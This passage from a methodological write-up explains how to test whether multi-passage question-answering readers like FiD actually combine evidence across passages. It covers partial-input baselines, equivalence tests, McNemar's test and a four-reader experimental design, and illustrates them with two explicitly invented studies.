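A nonsignificant difference between two readers does not establish that they perform equally well. To establish that, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest gap they would treat as no difference, then show that the confidence interval for the gap lies inside that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. None of the 2021 reader comparisons set such a margin.

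Repeating the experiment can help as much as adding questions. Part of the noise comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently after another training run or, if it is a language model, on another try. Wang found that this part is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. In a 198-question example from Miller, averaging ten answers per question lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. For trained readers like FiD, the equivalent is averaging over several training runs, which takes a lot of compute.

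It is much cheaper to know which questions matter. If researchers could pick out the 108 questions that need composition, the gap on those would be 40 points. With d at 0.5, the formula asks for only about 25 questions. (It is not very accurate for samples that small, but 108 would be plenty.)

### Why a weak single-passage baseline is not enough

A question does not necessarily require combining passages just because a single-passage reader gets it wrong. Dataset creators may still use the reader's errors to select such questions, or conclude that a whole dataset requires combining passages because the reader does badly on it.

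*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows what is wrong with this reasoning. It studies natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers often test datasets for this task with a model that receives only the hypothesis. If the model does well, the dataset contains a shortcut, and if it does badly, they tend to consider the dataset sound.

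Feng and colleagues built a dataset that passes this check but is still trivial to solve. They added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Code word A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant "implies", A with F meant "contradicts", and A with D meant "neither". The other combinations worked in the same way. One code word alone doesn't help a model do better than chance, but the two together let it get every example right without understanding either sentence.

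They then looked for a natural shortcut of this kind in SNLI, a widely used dataset. A BERT model that received only the hypothesis was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 per cent, so with one extra word the model solved 15 per cent of the examples that had seemed hard. For example, one hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", and the extra word was "camera". Children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, so the model answered "contradicts", a conclusion a person would not draw from that one word.

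The same thing can happen with passages. Suppose every question in a dataset resembles the Ostrell Prize question, and the distractors give the birthplaces of people who appear in no other passage. Mira Tolland is then the only person named in two passages. A joint reader could return the birthplace of whoever is named twice, without using the fact that Tolland won the prize. A single-passage reader can't do this because it processes each passage separately, so it would have to guess. The dataset would then seem to require composition, even though a joint reader could get a perfect score just by matching names.

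A further distractor, "Jonas Verrell presented the 1987 Ostrell Prize," would expose the trick, because both names would then occur twice and only the verb would identify the winner. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the run but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer must come from moving the cue.

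A strong partial-input baseline does not show that full models ignore the rest of their input. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used 600 edited examples to test whether they do. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding an ox in a desert. They changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a green field to an ox carrying her across the Sahara, so that it implies the hypothesis instead of contradicting it. A model given only the hypothesis receives the same input before and after the edit, so it has no basis for changing its answer.

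A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences, from data full of shortcuts, got 75 to 90 per cent of the edited examples right for seven of the eight kinds of change. For the eighth, where the right answer changed from "neither" to "implies", it got only 42 per cent right. So the model had mostly learned to use the premise, even though it often didn't need to. FiD may likewise have learned to use a second passage, but these results come from a different task with much shorter inputs.

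### A design with four readers

An experiment could combine parts of the studies described so far to separate selection, pooling and composition. It would compare four readers built from one pretrained model.

| Reader | How it processes the passages | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Best-passage | One at a time, then returns the answer with the highest score | Select |
| Pooled | One at a time, then adds up the support for each answer | Select and pool |
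| Blocked | All in one input, with attention between passages switched off | Select, pool, and compose while answering |
| Full | All in one input, with full attention | Select, pool, and compose while encoding or answering |

The blocked reader's answer can still draw on every passage, so composition could appear at either of the last two steps, from pooled to blocked or from blocked to full.

1. Use one pretrained model for all four readers. When Luo and colleagues compared extractive and generative readers, the winner depended on whether they had started from T5 or BART.
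2. Give every reader the same passages and the same answer format. The pooled reader can write an answer for each passage, then score every answer it has written against every passage.
3. Train each reader in its own condition instead of switching off attention in a finished model. Use the same questions and spend the same effort on tuning.
4. Sort the test questions by the size of the smallest set of passages that is enough to settle the answer. "Settle" excludes guessing that Harrowick must be right because it is the only town.
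5. Run the model without passages and remove every question it gets right, for all four readers alike. Invented facts make this easier.
6. Compare the readers question by question, over several training runs, with the margin for a tie fixed in advance.

Researchers have to sort the questions before running the readers, so that the sorting doesn't depend on what any reader got right. Suppose two copies of the same reader each answer half of the questions correctly, and exactly one copy is right on 15 per cent of them. On 7.5 per cent of all questions, the second copy is right and the first is wrong. If researchers kept only the half that the first copy missed, the second would score 15 per cent on them and the first 0. The second copy would seem to have a skill that the first lacks, though the two differ only by chance.

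People can sort ordinary questions by hand, but building the questions from known facts is more reliable. Researchers can then check the questions, rather than the model, by removing passages, the idea behind Trivedi and colleagues' disconnected-reasoning test. A careful person should be unable to determine the answer if any one passage in the set is missing.

For the paired comparison in the last step, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues recommend. It ignores the questions on which both readers are right or both wrong. If b is the number that only the first reader got right and c the number that only the second did, the test computes

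(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats the gap as significant if the result is above 3.84. Researchers should report b and c themselves as well, because equal scores can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

### Two invented results

Suppose two research groups each run this experiment on their own set of 2,000 questions, half of which need two passages. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of correct answers.

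| Invented study and questions | Best-passage | Pooled | Blocked | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, one passage is enough | 60 | 68 | 68 | 69 |
| Study A, two passages needed | 30 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Study A, all questions | 45 | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Study B, one passage is enough | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Study B, two passages needed | 30 | 30 | 44 | 49 |
| Study B, all questions | 45 | 45.5 | 52.5 | 55 |

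A contest between only the best-passage and full readers would give the same result in both studies, 45 against 55.

In Study A, pooling explains nearly all of the gain. The pooled reader never processes two passages together, yet it achieves 9 of the 10 points of improvement. It gains even on the questions that need two passages, which could happen if each passage gives a different clue about the same person, as in the question about Galileo. On those 1,000 questions, suppose that only the full reader is right on 60 and only the pooled reader is right on 50. McNemar's test gives 10² / 110 = 0.9, well below the 5 per cent significance threshold of 3.84. The 95 per cent interval for the full reader's advantage runs from about −1 to 3 points, so a large benefit from joint reading is unlikely. Because the interval extends beyond 2 points, it does not show that the readers are equivalent to within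 2 points. The full reader might also be able to compose evidence across passages, but these questions rarely required it.

In Study B, adding up scores across passages does not help at all on the two-passage questions. On these questions, the blocked reader scores 14 points higher than the pooled reader, and the full reader scores another 5 points higher. If only the blocked reader is right on 190 of the questions and only the pooled reader on 50, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 140² / 240 ≈ 82. The blocked and full readers do no better than the pooled reader when a single passage is enough, so they are not simply stronger models. The natural explanation is that they combine evidence from the two passages, mostly after encoding them.

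Even so, the joint readers in Study B might only be matching names. To check, the researchers could write two versions of each question, one in which Tolland won the prize and one in which Verrell did, with each name appearing in the same number of passages. A reader would get credit only if it answered both versions correctly. A best-passage or pooled reader would score about zero, because it would give the same town both times.

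The questions that need only one passage also measure how much joint reading lowers accuracy. Long inputs full of distractors make readers less accurate, so a blocked reader could easily score 3 points below the pooled one on those questions. If the two then tied on the two-passage questions, composition might be making up for the loss. The test should therefore compare the blocked reader's gain over the pooled reader on the two kinds of question. This takes more data because the difference between the gains has the noise of both comparisons. With d at 0.15 in each group, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 940 questions per group.

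### What would still be unknown

Success on built questions does not show that a reader combines evidence across passages when it answers ordinary ones. Built questions state each fact plainly and always come with all the passages they need. Search queries rarely do, and one good passage is usually enough to answer them, so the full reader from Study B might answer them by relying on one passage.

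Ordinary questions might also fail to show that the reader combines passages. On a benchmark where 3 per cent of the questions need two passages, its 19-point advantage over the pooled reader on those questions would shrink to 0.57 points overall. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 36,000 questions, three times as many as in TriviaQA's test set. Researchers could instead edit the passages behind ordinary questions, for example by changing which animal the reserve in the bonobo question protects and adding a passage about that animal. But such an edit introduces a competing answer that the original question did not have, and the competing answer may cause the reader to start combining passages.

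If the full reader did no better than the pooled one on questions that need composition, that result would apply only to one model after one course of training. More examples, a larger model or a different training objective might produce the ability to combine evidence. Path-FiD, for example, beat FiD on MuSiQue with the same architecture, and this one success is enough to show that an architecture can learn more than it does from its ordinary training. A failed attempt may only mean that nobody has yet found the right training.
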